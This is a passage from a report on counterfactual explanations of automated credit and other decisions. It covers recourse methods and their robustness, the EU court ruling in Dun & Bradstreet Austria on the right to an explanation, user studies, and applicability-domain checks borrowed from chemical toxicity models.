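An altered case is plausible only if it could describe a real person. In a second example, a diabetes model, Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range seen in the training data. This rules out a person aged 140 but not an odd combination of ordinary values. Dandl and colleagues instead measure the distance from the altered case to the nearest training cases. NICE can use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training data. An altered case that the autoencoder reconstructs badly is probably unlike the training data.

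Plausibility is especially hard to ensure with images. A search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label for a picture often finds one that people can barely see. Attackers use the same calculation to fool classifiers. The altered picture is a valid counterfactual, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about what the classifier recognises.

Rules for each feature can limit the advice to changes a person can make. Virgolin and Fracaros specify whether a feature may rise, fall or change at all. Age, for example, may only rise. Ana cannot undo a missed payment, so under such rules her only option is a higher income. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to let the search change race and sex, because otherwise it cannot reveal that the model uses them.

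The last demand is for several alternatives. Dandl and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered cases and repeatedly combines and mutates them. It returns each case that no other case matches or beats on every measure. They argue that several alternatives are more likely than one to include something that suits the person's unstated preferences. Each valid alternative also gives an auditor another example of a change that alters the model's prediction.

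### Why following the advice may not work

A counterfactual describes what the model does when one input changes and the others stay the same. In practice, features rarely change alone. Dandl and colleagues give the example of someone whose income rises because of a new position and more experience, and who is also older by then. If Ana reached an income of 40 by changing jobs, but a gap between pay cheques made her miss another payment, her score would fall to 20.

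To allow for such links, the software needs a causal model, which specifies how features affect one another. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) compares the problem to finding a mountain refuge. The nearest refuge in a straight line may not be the quickest to reach, so a walker with a map of the terrain might choose a different one. Similarly, accounting for causes can change how the software ranks the options, as well as the steps for reaching each one.

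Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and explain. They also intended counterfactuals to help people find errors in their data. If Ana learns that an income of 40 would have got her the loan, and her income really is 40, she has found an error in her file. Correcting it changes nothing else about her, so the counterfactual is useful without a causal model.

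A change can also alter the prediction without altering what the model is supposed to predict. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, consider a model that selects applicants for software-engineering interviews. A rejected applicant might be advised to earn a master's degree or to contribute more often to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earning a degree improves the applicant's skills, whereas GitHub activity is a result of skill, and software can fake it with automatic daily contributions. If many people do that, activity stops predicting skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. People who followed the advice would then be rejected again. König and colleagues therefore want advice to cover only features that cause the outcome.

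Some changes make a loan applicant more likely to repay, while others only raise the score. Even the first kind may not work for a given person. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that a new application is a second decision about the same person, whose unrecorded circumstances may have changed since the first.

### Twenty-seven methods compared

Researchers use the word "recourse" for advice on how to reverse a decision. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods of producing recourse on four datasets and four kinds of model, with up to 50 people in each test. The table shows results for five of the methods on a neural network that predicts whether people will default on credit.

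| Method | Valid answers | Inputs changed, out of 20 | Distance from the original | Distance from the nearest training cases | Seconds for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (the 2017 search) | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| CoGS (genetic search) | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| CFVAE (a network that generates realistic cases) | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| DiCE (several varied answers) | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
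| ROAR (allows for small changes in the model) | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 61 |

The 2017 search produced the counterfactuals closest to the original cases, but it failed for three in ten people. The distances appear to cover only the people for whom it succeeded, who may have been the easiest cases. CoGS, from Virgolin and Fracaros, usually changed a single input. CFVAE produced the most realistic counterfactuals, but they were very far from the original cases. ROAR changed all 20 inputs, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark was meant to hold fixed. An auditor should therefore check that a method's counterfactuals meet the constraints set for them.

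Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall and that results on one model do not carry over to another. For example, a method called LARR always found a valid answer for a simple linear model of reoffending but never for a neural network trained on the same data. NICE was not among the 27 methods they compared.

### What no method can promise

Better software will not resolve every conflict between these demands. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine properties that an explanation method might have. They prove that there are seven combinations of these properties that no method can satisfy for every model and every person.

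One of the impossible combinations concerns blame. Ana might want to know which part of her record caused the refusal, meaning that any other value there would have changed the decision. No part of her record meets this test. An income of 35 would still have been too low, two missed payments would have been worse than one, and changing both could leave her with a lower score. A method that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes name a part that does not meet the test.

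A person might also want a new value that changes the decision whatever happens to the other features. An income of 70 would do this for Ana, who would then get a loan with any number of missed payments up to four, the highest number in the data. In some other models, no such value exists. For example, a lender might approve people with either a mortgage or a car loan but refuse people with both or neither. An applicant with neither could get approved by taking out a mortgage, but she would be refused if she also took out a car loan. A method limited to guaranteed changes would therefore give her no result.

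Amgoud and Cooper show that methods which look for the closest altered case give a weaker guarantee. The change these methods find alters the decision only if the rest of the person's record stays the same. For example, an income of 40 gets Ana a loan if she has one missed payment, but not if she has two. The auditor therefore learns how the model behaves near one point, but not how the lender treats people with different records.

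### When the lender changes its model

The statement also describes only one version of the model. A minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just beyond it, so a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate it. The table shows what would happen to four possible answers for Ana if the small lender raised its threshold from 30 to 32, or if she went to the second lender, which fitted a least-squares formula to the small lender's decisions.

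| Altered application | Scaled distance from Ana | Score | Threshold of 32 | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, one missed payment | 0.67 | 30 | refused | refused |
| Income 34, no missed payments | 1.00 | 34 | approved | refused |
| Income 45, one missed payment (D) | 1.22 | 35 | approved | approved |
| Income 38, no missed payments (B) | 1.44 | 38 | approved | refused |

The smallest change fails first, and the only answer that works in every case is the one NICE copied from D, which seemed larger than necessary. A more distant answer can still fail, as B's record shows. The second lender puts less weight on missed payments relative to income, so a clean record helps Ana less there.

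Kostrzewa and Zięba measured this effect on four datasets. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks and tested them on eight kinds of changed model, with 25 models of each kind for every original network. On breast-tumour data, 96% of the counterfactuals from the 2017 search remained valid after small random changes to the network's weights, but only 50% did after retraining on the same data from new random starting values. Across the four datasets, such retraining changed only 4.6% of ordinary predictions, so many counterfactuals can fail even when few predictions change.

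A formal guarantee may not cover the way a model actually changes. One method in the comparison, APΔS, has a probabilistic guarantee against small changes in a network's weights. On the tumour data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting values.

Another method, RobX, averages the model's scores for many points around a proposed answer and subtracts a penalty if the scores vary. If the result is too low, RobX moves the answer towards an approved training case. At least 99.4% of its answers survived in every test. But on all four datasets, the stricter of its two settings gave the most distant answers of any method, so an applicant would have to do more to follow them.

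Similarly accurate models can disagree in the same way even without retraining. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 24 linear models on German credit data and considered only changes within a fixed distance of each applicant. On average, a single model had a successful change within that distance for 92.5% of applicants. For 64.4%, every model had one, though not necessarily the same one. For 57.2%, one change worked for all 24 models. With 12 decision trees, a single model had a successful change for 99.5% of applicants on average, and one change worked for all 12 trees for 53.4%.

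Requiring acceptance by every model is stricter than what an applicant normally faces, since a lender uses one model at a time. Larger changes also helped. When Jabbari raised the permitted distance from 2 to 5, the search found one change that worked for all the linear models for 99.7% of applicants. A real applicant may not be able to make a change that large.

Results also vary widely among methods designed to withstand such changes. Ahmed and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a neural network trained on one version of the German credit data, then tested them on a network trained on a corrected version. Across seven of these methods, the share of counterfactuals that remained valid ranged from 34% to 100%. LARR had the best result, though it had found no valid counterfactuals for the reoffending network.

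An auditor should therefore record which version of the model produced a counterfactual, and can resubmit the same altered cases whenever the provider releases a new version. If Ana earns the extra 6,000 euros and the lender refuses her again, the auditor can tell from the record whether her circumstances or the model changed.

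## Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the duty to explain a refusal

Ana cannot query the lender's model, so she depends on the lender to tell her why it refused her and what would have changed its decision. The EU's highest court decided what companies must tell people in her position in a case about a ten-euro-a-month phone contract.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer identified in the court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy enough, and the operator relied on that rating.

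### CK's search for an explanation

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to this information when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The company went to court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

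It had told CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had given CK nothing more. She then turned to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what exactly the company should hand over. The expert listed:

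- the personal data behind the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor in the formula
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's

With all this, CK could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's, as a reader can do for Ana with the small lender's table. The Vienna court had a particular reason to want such a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to her being refused a ten-euro contract.

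### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the GDPR. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. Scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Goodman and Flaxman, who found one in 2017, and Wachter, who denied it in the same year that she and her colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations.

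The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually followed, clearly enough for the person to see which of her data went into the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is missing from the provisional English text of that passage. This probably changes little, since it is hard to describe a procedure without explaining how it uses the data.

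Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The small lender could still explain its rule to Ana in one line, as income minus 10 points for each missed payment. A city could not meet the duty by printing the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model, but the model's complexity would not excuse the city from giving an explanation.

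Langenbucher and Bauer object in *Explaining Credit Scores* that this reasoning keeps the formula from experts who could have explained it to consumers or audited it. The Court gave CK no general right to demand a formula, though it did not forbid companies to disclose one.

A company also cannot withhold information just by declaring its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

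Some national courts had previously asked for less. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to give only a global explanation, meaning the weight of each factor across all cases. The Court of Justice also requires an explanation of the individual result.

### How far a change would have altered the result

The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to explain a decision by telling the person "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. Langenbucher and Bauer take this to mean counterfactual explanations. If the lender told Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 euros, that counterfactual would fit the Court's description.

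But the Court's wording covers much more than that. It prescribes no method or measure of distance, and it does not require the smallest change or specify which data to vary. The lender could tell Ana that she needed an income of 40,000 euros, that 45,000 would have been enough, or that she would have succeeded without the missed payment. The lender might even satisfy a court by telling her that each missed payment lowers her score by 10 points, which describes how her score varies but does not identify a change that would have reversed the refusal.

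The word "result" is also ambiguous when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. Langenbucher and Bauer suppose that the phone operator compared CK's score with a fixed minimum, which was not at issue in the case. If the small lender bought its scores from an outside company, that company could tell Ana that every extra 1,000 euros of income adds a point, but it would have to know the lender's threshold to tell her that she needed 6,000 euros more.

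The scoring company still owes her an explanation, because the Court held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But someone in CK's position may have to ask both companies before she learns what would have got her the contract.

### Duties in other laws

Borrowers in the EU now have a further right under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), when a lender uses automated processing to assess consumers, they can ask for a person to intervene, for a clear explanation of the assessment, and for a review of both the assessment and the decision. They can also put forward their own view.

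Górski points out that the directive applies whenever automated processing is "involved", while the GDPR's rule concerns decisions based "solely" on it. Ana could therefore rely on the directive even if an employee had considered her application and made the final decision. The explanation must cover the "logic" of the processing and its effects on the decision, but Górski finds these terms vague. A lender might read them as requiring only a notice that it used an AI system, or a full account of how the model handled Ana's data.

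Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to learn an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for recruitment and credit, but only where no other EU law already provides the right. Górski therefore thinks it does not apply to credit scoring, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also notes that the GDPR's right takes precedence. Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whose recruiter consulted an AI ranking but did not rely on it heavily enough for the GDPR's right to apply.

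The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the new timetable, under which the first three sections of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems that Article 86 covers, while the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right already applies.

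But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A company could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86, and the timetable does not settle whether that argument is correct.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Ana's notice might accurately list insufficient income and a missed payment, but the lender would not have to tell her how much more income she needed. A counterfactual gives that figure, though it may leave out the missed payment.

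### Whether people understand a counterfactual

The Court required an explanation because people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Researchers have rarely tested whether counterfactuals provide that understanding. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

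Their own experiment had 127 participants and a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer with a sentence about it. One group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another would read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group would read only that he was over the limit. All participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

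| Sentence shown | Participants | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change that would alter the result | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| A cause of the result | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Only the result | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The predictions cover both rounds, and each rating is the sum of eight answers, each scored from 1 to 5. Half of the people were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

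People who saw counterfactuals correctly predicted about two more cases in 40 than the control group, a small but statistically significant gain. They did not predict significantly better than people who saw causes, but they were much more satisfied and trusted the app more. Their satisfaction and trust ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that counterfactuals create unearned trust.

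Participants in the experiment saw 40 explanations of other people's cases, while CK would receive one explanation of her own, so the experiment can't show how well she would understand it. But even after seeing 40 counterfactuals, participants predicted only about 64% of cases correctly, so an applicant is unlikely to learn much from a single one about how a model treats other people.

The type of feature also mattered. In the second round, participants in all groups got better at cases that depended on sex or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. People may therefore find it harder to learn from explanations about quantities, such as income.

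Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, suggest turning quantities into categories. A lender could tell Ana that she needed a "medium" income instead of a "low" one. She might remember this more easily, but it wouldn't tell her the figure was 40,000 euros.

Other experiments have found a wider gap between feeling informed about a system and being able to predict it. Warren, Keane and Byrne describe one with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative said they understood the app better than people without explanations did. But they predicted its advice no better, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

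*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an opposite result from Wang and Yin, in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably making them more confident. To prove that its explanations work, a lender would therefore have to ask customers what the model would decide in a slightly different case, rather than survey their opinions of the explanations.

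There is less evidence on whether counterfactuals help people challenge a decision. The participants in the alcohol experiment had nothing to contest. But Warren, Keane and Byrne cite research in which people spotted unfairness in individual cases better with explanations of what would change the result than with other kinds, including explanations based on similar cases.

### What an explanation gives a person to dispute

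Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply with the law while the customer learns nothing useful. He also argues more broadly that explaining a decision does not justify it. This applies to counterfactuals too, since Ana would receive the same one whether or not she would have repaid the loan. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany reached a similar conclusion in 2026, finding that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

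One reply is that an explanation can be useful without proving an error. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it is enough for the information to show a serious possibility of error, which justifies a review. Whether a counterfactual shows this possibility depends on what went wrong.

It works best for discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired if he'd either had one more year of experience or been white. The extra year is the smaller change, so an employer that reported only the smallest change would never mention race. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the larger change too.

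A thorough search for discrimination takes many queries because it has to test combinations of features. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man, even though all four have the same record. With race and sex there are three changes to test (race, sex, or both), and with ten yes-or-no features there are 1,023.

A counterfactual is less helpful when the model's general pattern does not fit the person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows enough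 medicine to see that the pattern does not fit him.

A counterfactual can expose an error in a person's record, as Wachter and colleagues hoped, but only if it mentions the feature that is wrong. Suppose Ana earns 41,000 euros but a clerk typed 34,000. If the lender tells her only that she needed a clean payment record, she will check her payments, find that the lender has them right, and perhaps give up.

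Huang and Grote therefore recommend that lenders show applicants their data. The Court of Justice similarly distinguished checking one's data from getting an explanation, holding that the right to check comes from another part of the same article of the GDPR. Ana needs both rights, because she can find the wrong income in a copy of her record and learn from the counterfactual that correcting it would have got her the loan.

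To make counterfactuals more useful in disputes, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. Ana could then ask what would have happened if she had been a man, or ten years older. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions might be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information, and case workers would add to the cost. Langenbucher and Bauer would instead have a public body with access to the model produce standard explanations, so companies could not choose the ones that make them look good.

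CK could dispute the company's account because it did not fit the refusal. If she had good credit, the operator should not have refused her a ten-euro contract. The Court of Justice held that, if the Vienna court confirms this discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal.

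## Chemical toxicity models, and when a prediction is out of range

If the lender explained its formula to Ana, she would know how it produced her result, but not whether the training data included anyone like her. Regulators who accept a predicted toxicity in place of a laboratory test ask whether the model's training data included similar chemicals. An auditor who has the training data can use the regulators' checks on a model used to make decisions about people.

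### Why regulators want to know a model's limits

Chemists can predict some properties of a substance, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. They call such a model a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) and its features descriptors. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) explains that the EU's chemicals law, REACH, lets companies use QSAR predictions when they lack enough test data, provided they can justify the model's validity.

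The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things such a justification should contain: a clearly defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The applicability domain is the region of inputs for which a model's predictions are considered reliable. The OECD asks for one because every QSAR is a simplification that works only for certain chemical structures, properties and ways of causing harm.

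Guidance from the OECD (2007) illustrates the idea with alcohols, whose narcotic effect changes steadily with molecular weight. Suppose a chemist fits a line to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is in the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside. The guidance adds that a model's accuracy figures are meaningful only for chemicals inside the domain.

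At first, regulators mainly checked models. They found that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added a check on each prediction. The assessor asks whether the input was correct, whether the substance is in the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor normally drops the prediction, but may keep it if, for example, nobody can test the substance and the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the edge of the domain, the decision depends on other evidence of reliability, such as the model's performance on similar substances.

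Many developers still don't define a domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) covers models that predict whether chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones and finds no explicit domain for 32 of them (about 37%).

### Five tests on the small lender

The OECD does not prescribe a particular test, and *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a free software library for chemists, includes 11. The five main kinds appear below roughly from loosest to strictest, although the order can vary with the data and the chosen limits.

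To compare them, suppose a new applicant to the small lender earns 80,000 euros and has missed four payments, written (80, 4). The score is 80 − 40 = 40, so the lender approves the loan.

**Range.** A range check tests whether each value lies within the span seen in training:

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every feature j.

Training incomes run from 15,000 to 90,000 euros and missed payments from 0 to 4, so the applicant who earns 80,000 euros and missed four payments passes the range check. But the check tests each feature separately, not in combination, and the only person in the training data who missed four payments earned 15,000 euros.

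**Convex hull.** A case is inside the hull if it is a mixture of the training cases with some weights wᵢ:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

The lender's hull is the triangle between E, H and G, which are also its archetypes. Only H has missed four payments, so a mixture that averages four must be all H, with an income of 15. At an income of 80, no point in the hull has more than 0.53 missed payments, so the applicant at (80, 4) is far outside it.

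**Leverage.** This measures how far a case is from the average of the training data, allowing for how widely the features vary and whether they vary together:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

Here X is the table of training cases with an extra column of ones, x is the new case written in the same form, and the prime mark swaps rows and columns. The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of features plus one and n is the number of training cases. For the lender, this is 3 × 3/7, or about 1.29. Ana's leverage is 0.15, and the applicant at (80, 4) has a leverage of 2.31.

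Leverage, like the scaled distance used for Ana's neighbours, does not depend on the units. Its weakness is that it measures from a single centre, so if most of the data lay in a ring, someone in the empty middle would have very low leverage.

**Distance to the nearest training cases.** With each difference divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, as before, Ana is 0.22 from her nearest neighbour. The applicant at (80, 4) is 5.1 from G, the nearest case:

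10/9 + 4/1 ≈ 5.1.

The auditor has to choose a limit. Sahigara and colleagues tried several, including two and three times the average distance between training cases and their neighbours. The lender's training cases are on average 2.24 from their nearest neighbour. The applicant is out of range if the limit is twice that distance, about 4.5, but not if it is three times, about 6.7.

**Density.** This test estimates how crowded the data are around a case, usually by averaging its similarity to all the training cases:

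density(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ).

With the similarity function used earlier to choose the lender's prototypes, the density is 0.54 for Ana and 0.003 for the applicant at (80, 4). Unlike the range and hull tests, a density test can find empty areas inside the hull.

| Test | Ana | Applicant at (80, 4) | Flag if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | inside | inside | outside |
| Convex hull | inside | outside | outside |
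| Leverage | 0.15 | 2.31 | above 1.29 |
| Distance to nearest case | 0.22 | 5.1 | above 4.5 |
| Density | 0.54 | 0.003 | below a limit the auditor chooses |

A strict density limit can flag applicants with good records as out of range. G earns 90,000 euros and has never missed a payment. But if the lender removed G from the training data and treated G as a new applicant, the density would be about 0.001, even lower than for the applicant at (80, 4). The density is low because the lender has few customers like G, and it does not indicate how risky G is.

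### One compound that failed the check

*KidneyTox_v1.0 enables explainable artificial intelligence prediction of nephrotoxicity in small molecules* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a substance damages the kidneys. It uses 10 descriptors and 452 training chemicals. For a test chemical listed as compound 200, the check goes as follows:

1. Calculate the compound's 10 descriptors.
2. Put them into the leverage formula, which gives 0.229.
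3. Compare this with the warning level, which the researchers set at 0.066.
4. Flag the compound as outside the domain, because its leverage is more than three times the limit.

Three other test compounds also exceeded the limit. Under the OECD framework, an assessor would normally set aside predictions for chemicals like these.

The researchers calculated their leverage limit of 0.066 as 3 × 10/452, where 10 is the number of descriptors. The OECD uses the number of descriptors plus one, which gives 0.073. All four compounds exceed both limits, but a compound with a leverage of 0.07 would exceed only the researchers' limit, so an auditor should recalculate a provider's limit before relying on it.

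Passing the leverage test would not have been enough either. The OECD guidance warns that a chemical with a small leverage may contain a toxic group of atoms that no training chemical had. For example, certain esters become much more toxic when a halogen atom, such as chlorine, is at one particular position. If the descriptors do not record that position, such an ester can still have a small leverage.

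Some software therefore combines several kinds of evidence. VEGA, a toxicity prediction tool, gives each prediction an index from 0 to 1. The index depends on how similar the molecule is to the training chemicals, whether its descriptors fall within the ranges in the training data, whether its fragments appear in those data, and how accurately the model predicts its nearest neighbours. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* (2026) used VEGA to help assess two cosmetic ingredients and accepted only predictions with an index of at least 0.70.

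Including the neighbours' accuracy is an improvement, because a model can be consistently wrong about a group of chemicals that is well represented in its training data. But a single index can still look good when one of its components has failed, so an auditor should also ask for the component scores.

### When almost everyone is out of range

With hundreds of features, the problem can be the opposite. Suppose that each of the 315 features in a model like Rotterdam's has a permitted range that covers 99% of people, and that the features are independent. The chance that an ordinary person passes every check is

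0.99³¹⁵ ≈ 0.04.

The check would flag about 96% of ordinary people. The true share would be lower because real features overlap, and a yes-or-no feature can't be out of range if the training data contain both answers.

The result also depends heavily on how wide the ranges are. For a continuous feature, the chance that a new person from the same population falls below the lowest or above the highest of n training values is 2/(n + 1). With 199 training cases this is 1%, as in the example. With Rotterdam's 12,707 it is 0.016%, so checking 315 independent features would flag about 5% of people. But a developer who trims the extremes to remove typing errors narrows every range and may flag nearly everyone.

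Hull tests have a worse problem, which more data can rarely cure. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones falls to zero unless N grows exponentially, at least about as fast as

2^(d/2)/d.

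For 315 features, this is roughly 10⁴⁵ training cases. Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, so the number indicates only the scale of the problem.

The researchers also tested real images. They ran the images through a neural network trained on photographs, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 internal values at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

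| Images | Training images | Inside, 10 values | Inside, 20 values | Inside, 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that image classifiers almost always work on inputs outside the hull. Many of these classifiers are very accurate, so an input's position outside the hull cannot by itself indicate a poor prediction.

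Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. In the last hidden layer of the networks he studied, most test images were inside the hull. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, because measures of closeness to the training data were more strongly related to accuracy. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that all the CIFAR test images were outside the hull of the training images, but not far outside, which helps explain how a model can work well there.

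A hull test is useful to an auditor when there are only a handful of features, as with the small lender. With 315 features, it would probably flag everyone as out of range, so the auditor should measure distance instead, as the credibility scores for images did. If a provider with a large model reports that nearly all its applicants are inside the hull, the auditor should ask how many features the test used.

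### What models do beyond their data

A model returns a prediction for any numbers a user enters, however strange. When those numbers are far from the training data, the prediction depends mostly on the type of model.

A linear score keeps changing at the same rate outside the range of the data. The small lender's formula would approve someone with an income of 300 and 27 missed payments, because the score is exactly 30, although nobody in the data missed more than four. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, describe a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's yearly income, which implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000.

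A decision tree's prediction stays constant once an input is past the last split. A tree that only checks whether income is above 37 reproduces all seven of the lender's training decisions. It gives the same answer for an income of 38 as for one of 3,800, and it would approve the applicant at (80, 4) even with 40 missed payments, because it doesn't use missed payments. The predictions of a large collection of trees, like Rotterdam's, also stay constant beyond the last split.

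The flat answer has no more evidence behind it than the growing one, though it may look more cautious. The true relationship can also change beyond the range of the data. The OECD guidance describes a series of aldehydes, a family of organic chemicals, whose toxicity follows a steady trend up to about ten carbon atoms. Longer aldehydes harm organisms by a different mechanism, so the trend no longer holds. A line or a tree fitted to the shorter ones would miss this change.

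An auditor can find out which behaviour a model has by raising one feature step by step, well past its training range, and watching the score. Query access is enough for this if the provider discloses the range and returns scores.

### Testing what-if questions

King and Zeng used the hull to test political questions, such as what would have happened if a country had been a democracy. They were concerned about model dependence, which is how much an answer changes when the analyst picks a different model that fits the data about as well.

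For example, suppose another analyst of the lender's data deducts 14 points for each missed payment instead of 10 and keeps the threshold at 30. The new formula gives the same decision for all seven training cases, and Ana still does not get the loan, with a score of 20. But the applicant at (80, 4) now scores 80 − 56 = 24 and no longer gets the loan. The training decisions cannot show which formula is right about this applicant.

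King and Zeng prove a general limit on such disagreements. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models that give nearly the same answer at a point X* in the middle of the data, and suppose that neither changes faster than a fixed rate, L₁ or L₂. Then, at any other point x, approximately,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance(x, X*).

The models' predictions can therefore differ more the farther a case is from the data. They may still agree far away, but the data don't guarantee it. Searching for a better-fitting model does not help, because there are no nearby cases to compare the candidates on.

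Until then, few researchers could apply a hull test to more than eight or nine features, because a hull in more dimensions has too many faces to list. King and Zeng check whether some weighted average of the training cases equals the case in question. Standard optimisation software can do this in seconds, without constructing the hull.

They applied the test to a widely used dataset on countries. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that were otherwise similar. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside. When they changed every full democracy into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy, only 28.4% of the 5,814 altered cases were inside. The share was 53.1% for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6% for autocracies turned into democracies.

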